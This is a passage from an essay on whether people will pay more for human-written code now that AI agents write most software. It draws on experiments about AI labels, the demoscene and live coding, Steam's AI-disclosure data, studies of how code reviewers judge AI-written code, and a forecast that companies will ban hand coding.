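Players offered 47 cents on average for the games that AI designed alone and 37 cents for those that amateurs designed. Conlon and Schwardmann then recruited 180 professionals, including game developers, graphic designers and makers of online content. Players rated the professionals' games above the amateurs' but below the AI's, even for creativity. The professionals had expected players to offer about 17 cents more for their games than for the AI's. Conlon and Schwardmann also found no sign of a small group of exceptional people whose games beat the AI's best.

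The experiment is evidence against the idea that human taste will always give people an edge over AI. It is weaker evidence about mastery, because participants had little room to show it in a few messages about a one-minute game, and only 51 of the professionals worked in games. A person who spends months directing agents on a large program may develop skills that the experiment could not detect, although the AI would presumably also do better with more time.

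### Who can see the code?

People who use software usually can't tell whether its code is elegant or clumsy, or whether a person wrote it, whereas someone who can't play the violin can still hear that another person plays it well. A customer at the online shop's checkout sees that delivery is free, but not the function behind it. Most companies keep their source code secret, and most customers couldn't read it anyway.

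The people who can admire code are mostly programmers. There are enough of them to form an audience, but few read code for pleasure. Knuth was delighted to learn that Cornell University kept his books in its Fine Arts Library, but he admitted that nobody there seemed to use them.

Programmers have mostly come across each other's good code at work, as Lawson did. They may now read less of it, since companies like the one He and colleagues studied have handed much of their code review to AI. Taste in code also takes practice, so if fewer people write and read code closely, fewer will be able to tell an excellent function from an ordinary one. Poetry has the advantage that everyone who can read has the basic skill it requires.

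### Live coding, the demoscene and code-based art

A few art forms get around this problem by putting the code, or the difficulty of writing it, in front of an audience.

In live coding, a performer makes music or moving images by writing and changing a program while it runs, with the code projected on a screen. TOPLAP, an organisation that live coders founded in 2004, insists in its manifesto that performers show their screens. It also says the audience doesn't need to understand the code, just as people can enjoy watching a guitarist without knowing how to play. Since 2012, live coders have also performed at dance events called algoraves.

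The performance makes the code partly understandable to people who can't program. When the performer changes a number and the drums double in speed, dancers can see the change and hear its effect. They can also see a person taking a risk, because a mistake may stop the music. An agent could write the same code, but audiences come to watch a person do it, as they do with chess played in a hall. That probably makes live performance the form of hand coding safest from AI, but its audiences are small and can support few full-time performers.

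People in the demoscene write demos, which are programs that play animation and music. They show them at parties, where the audience usually votes for the best. The scene grew out of software piracy in the 1980s, when people who removed the copy protection from games added animated signatures. Some competitions limit the size of the program to 64 kilobytes, or even 4. Four kilobytes hold about 700 words of English text, and a typical phone photo is several hundred times as large. In 2009 the groups Rgba and TBC released *Elevated*, a 4-kilobyte demo that shows a flight over snowy mountains, with music. It calculates the landscape from formulas instead of storing pictures.

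Viewers who know about the size limit can be amazed by *Elevated* without reading its code. The program's small size lets non-programmers appreciate skill that they can't see directly. Competitions with such limits apply Knuth's point about limited tools.

Finland added the demoscene to its national inventory of living heritage in 2020, Germany did the same in 2021, and other countries, including Poland and the Netherlands, have since followed. These are national lists under a UNESCO convention, not UNESCO's own international list. A listing recognises a practice that a community passes on. It can help people who are asking for a grant or a venue, but it doesn't pay anyone to write demos. The scene has helped people earn money mostly by preparing them for other work. For example, members of the Finnish group Future Crew helped found the games company Remedy in 1995.

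A size limit doesn't stop people from using AI to write demos. People often write them at home, so demo party organisers could face the same problem as the Atari Homebrew Awards, which closed because nobody could check who had written the games. If agents become good at fitting mountain scenes into 4 kilobytes, a program's small size will no longer prove that its makers were ingenious.

Code-based artists write programs that generate images, and a few have earned a lot. Tyler Hobbs's program *Fidenza* (2021) produced 999 different abstract pictures. A collector paid about $3.3 million for one that August, near the peak of a craze for NFTs, which are digital certificates of ownership. Prices later collapsed. Collectors were buying pictures they hoped to resell for more, rather than the program, which anyone can read.

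In 2021, Sotheby's sold an NFT of Tim Berners-Lee's original source code for the World Wide Web for $5.4 million, the clearest case of somebody paying for code as an object. The code had been free to read for decades, so the buyer was paying for a connection with a famous person and a moment in history, which no AI agent and very few programmers can offer.

### The handmade effect

Ordinary craftspeople also earn something from the fact that a person made their products. In *The Handmade Effect*, Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer (2015) ran four studies and found that people preferred products described as handmade to those described as machine-made, in large part because they felt that handmade things symbolically "contain love". This feeling still mattered when the researchers checked for other explanations, including the maker's effort and pride, and the product's quality, uniqueness and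 authenticity.

Many people were willing to pay up to 17 per cent more for handmade versions of products including mugs, soap, leather goods and stationery, according to *Consumers value handmade products* (2015). They were keener on handmade gifts for people they loved, but not for more distant acquaintances, and they paid more for a handmade gift when they wanted to express love than when they wanted the product that worked best. Later research at Queensland University of Technology suggests that the effect also depends on the shopper. The university's *Made with Love* recommends emotional language for people who choose gifts carefully, but not for those in a hurry.

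Businesses buy most software because it works, and the handmade effect is weakest for purchases of that kind. Even the full 17 per cent premium would not help programmers much. In the earlier example, where an agent and a checker could do an eight-hour task for $85, it would raise the most a hand coder could charge from about $10.70 an hour to about $12.50. To earn the median developer's pay, the hand coder would need a client willing to pay six times the price of the AI version.

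There could still be a small trade in handmade software. Someone might pay a programmer to write a little game for a partner's birthday, with private jokes in it. But the buyer would mostly be paying for the jokes and the thought, and might be just as happy if an AI agent wrote the code.

### Does an AI label lower the price?

Many experiments have tested the opposite label by showing people the same work and telling some of them that AI made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) summarises the results for paintings, music and other creative work. People generally like a work less and find it less beautiful or profound when they believe AI made it, even if they say they can't tell AI's work from a person's. The usual explanations are that people value effort, a real connection with a maker, and the feelings and intentions they attribute to a human mind. In *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*,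 the bias against AI work persisted when AI had only helped a human artist.

People don't always act on these opinions when they have to spend money. Abel and Johnson, in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had 654 participants start reading a short story labelled as human-written or AI-generated. Those who saw the AI label thought less of the story, but they spent as much time reading it as the others did and were willing to give up as much of their study pay to finish it. Forty per cent of participants had said they would pay less for a story by AI, according to Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025).

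In music, by contrast, Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026), in *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI*, found that listeners liked AI-generated songs better than human ones but became less willing to pay for them once they knew AI had made them. Pop listeners accounted for most of the drop. In an earlier experiment with electronic dance music, labeling songs as AI-generated did not change how people rated them. Perhaps pop fans care more about who is singing.

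Conlon and Schwardmann's games are closer to software, and telling players whether a human or an AI had designed them had no detectable effect on what they would pay. Players who didn't know who had designed each game offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's, and players who did know offered 6.0 cents more. The gap between those two figures is well within chance. The players who weren't told had not guessed, since they thought a human was about equally likely to have designed either kind. Telling players that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either.

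The human designers in that experiment were anonymous, and Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that buyers might care more about a maker they know. An AI agent wrote the code for every game, so the experiment tested whether people would pay for human ideas and direction. Hand coding is even less visible to players, so they are less likely to pay extra for it.

### Games that disclose AI use

More money is at stake on Steam, the biggest shop for PC games. Since January 2024 its owner, Valve, has required developers to disclose AI-generated content on a game's page. About one in three new games had such a notice by mid-2026, according to fragwyz's *Three years of AI on Steam*, which covered 53,597 releases.

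Games that disclose AI use tend to do worse. In fragwyz's data, they were about 55 per cent as likely as other games to reach 100 reviews, a mark of modest success that corresponds to roughly 3,000 sales. PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam* describes an analysis by the firm Game Oracle of 9,879 games from 2025, in which games that disclosed AI use got about 53 per cent fewer reviews than others with similar publishers, developers and genres.

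Some of this gap probably reflects the games themselves. A developer in a hurry is more likely to use AI art and more likely to make a bad game. Game Oracle calculated that a hidden factor could explain away the penalty if it nearly tripled the odds of using AI and cut reviews by 22 per cent. Lack of effort could plausibly do both. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) warns about a similar problem with another comparison, in which AI games scored 11.9 percentage points lower in player reviews. The games they were compared with were unusually good, since all had at least 80 per cent positive reviews.

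Still, some players object to AI itself. *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam* (2026) found more complaints about AI in negative reviews of games that disclosed using it. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026) describes players who checked old copies of developers' web pages and treated any inconsistency as a sign of deceit.

Players object mostly to AI work they can see and hear. Of 400 unsuccessful AI games whose notices fragwyz read, 72 per cent mentioned AI art. Carless surveyed about 3,800 keen players in summer 2026 for *What do Steam fans really think about AI in games?*, and 31 per cent had a negative view of buying games with an AI notice. When he asked which uses of AI they accepted, they mentioned coding most often, about twice as often as rough drafts and placeholder art.

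Yet 56 per cent of the same players wanted developers to disclose the use of coding agents. They may want the information without minding the answer. Valve clarified in January 2026 that developers need not disclose AI tools that help with coding, so a game can now have entirely AI-written code and no disclosure. Players therefore have no easy way to find out which games have handwritten code, and Steam's sales figures can't show whether they would pay more for it.

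A developer could advertise that a person wrote every line, but buyers would have to believe it. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) argues that people can earn a premium for human work only if someone can verify that a human did it. One of its examples is Cara, a portfolio website for artists that bans AI images, though there is no evidence yet that this lets artists charge more for long. Code is harder to verify than a painting because a person can retype an agent's program character by character. Only 17 per cent of Carless's respondents believed that all developers fully disclosed AI art and sound, which players can at least inspect.

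### Do programmers value human code more?

Programmers can read code, so they might be expected to care most about who wrote it. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 447 software engineers at Microsoft in late 2025. Each engineer reviewed four pieces of code, each labelled as written with or without AI and by a junior or a very senior engineer. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so any difference in ratings had to come from the labels, not the code.

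The AI label made no measurable difference to how good the engineers thought the code was or how competent they thought its author, so they gave no extra credit for writing it without AI. They did rate the same code as better, more readable and more secure when they believed a senior engineer had written it.

Nearly all of these engineers themselves used AI to write code. An earlier study at a Chinese technology company, which Butler and colleagues discuss, found that reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9 per cent less competent, but the penalty came entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI. If that pattern is general, programmers' respect for unaided work will fade as AI use spreads. But some of the Microsoft engineers may have overlooked the label, and they were judging code for use at work, so they might still admire a handwritten 4-kilobyte demo.

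### Trust, liability and ownership

A client may have practical reasons to want a human author. In a survey reported in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 64.9 per cent of code reviewers said they initially trusted changes written by AI less than those written by people, and 10.9 per cent trusted them more. More experienced reviewers gave similar answers. The results differ from the Microsoft engineers', perhaps because these reviewers were comparing AI authors with human ones, while the engineers were always considering a human author, with or without AI's help.

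Distrust of AI agents can raise the price of hand-written code, because it makes checking an agent's work more expensive. But this premium is for reliability, and it will disappear if agents prove more reliable than people.

Clients may also want somebody they can sue, but that doesn't require hand-written code. A software firm can accept responsibility by contract for an agent's work, just as a building firm accepts responsibility for walls made of factory bricks.

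Copyright is a less obvious reason to pay for hand-written code. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not make somebody the author of what an AI system generates, so a company may be unable to stop rivals from copying code that an agent wrote entirely. That could matter to a company that sells programs its customers can copy. But a company can get some protection without having a skilled programmer write most of a program by hand. People can still claim copyright in the parts they write or creatively change, and a company that runs its software on its own servers can keep the code secret.

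### The predicted ban on hand coding

Dion Hinchcliffe, who heads research at the technology analysis firm Frontier, expects companies to treat handwritten code as a risk. In Frontier's *The Hand-Coding Ban Is Coming. The IT Jobs Apocalypse Isn't* (2026), he argues that people are expensive and inconsistent, and that airlines don't ask pilots to fly every routine stretch by hand to prove they are professionals. He would still let programmers write code by hand if they could justify it over an automated process that is easier to test and repeat.

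Hinchcliffe's main example is Epic Games, the company behind Fortnite. He cites a Bloomberg report from October 2026 that Epic had delayed a Disney-related game and that a project director had told the team to write no more code by hand. He notes that this instruction applied to one project, not the whole company. Epic's chief executive, Tim Sweeney, has argued that labelling games for AI use makes no more sense than labelling them by programming language.

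Hinchcliffe also reports figures that count against a quick ban. On a test by the security company Endor Labs, the best score for working code was 87.2 per cent, but the best score for code that was also secure was 37.4 per cent. He concludes that companies must check agents' code aggressively, not that people should write it. He would need people's scores on the same tasks to show that handwritten code is the greater risk, and he gives none.

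Even so, his prediction is plausible for routine code. A company that has built an elaborate system for testing its agents' code may not want an employee to bypass it, and other employees' agents may have trouble maintaining a program written in somebody's personal style. The qualities that Lawson admired in a colleague's code could then become a reason to reject it. Employers may still want some people to practise writing code by hand, as airlines need pilots who can take over when the autopilot fails. But these employers would be paying for the ability to step in, which a programmer could demonstrate in a training exercise whose code nobody uses.
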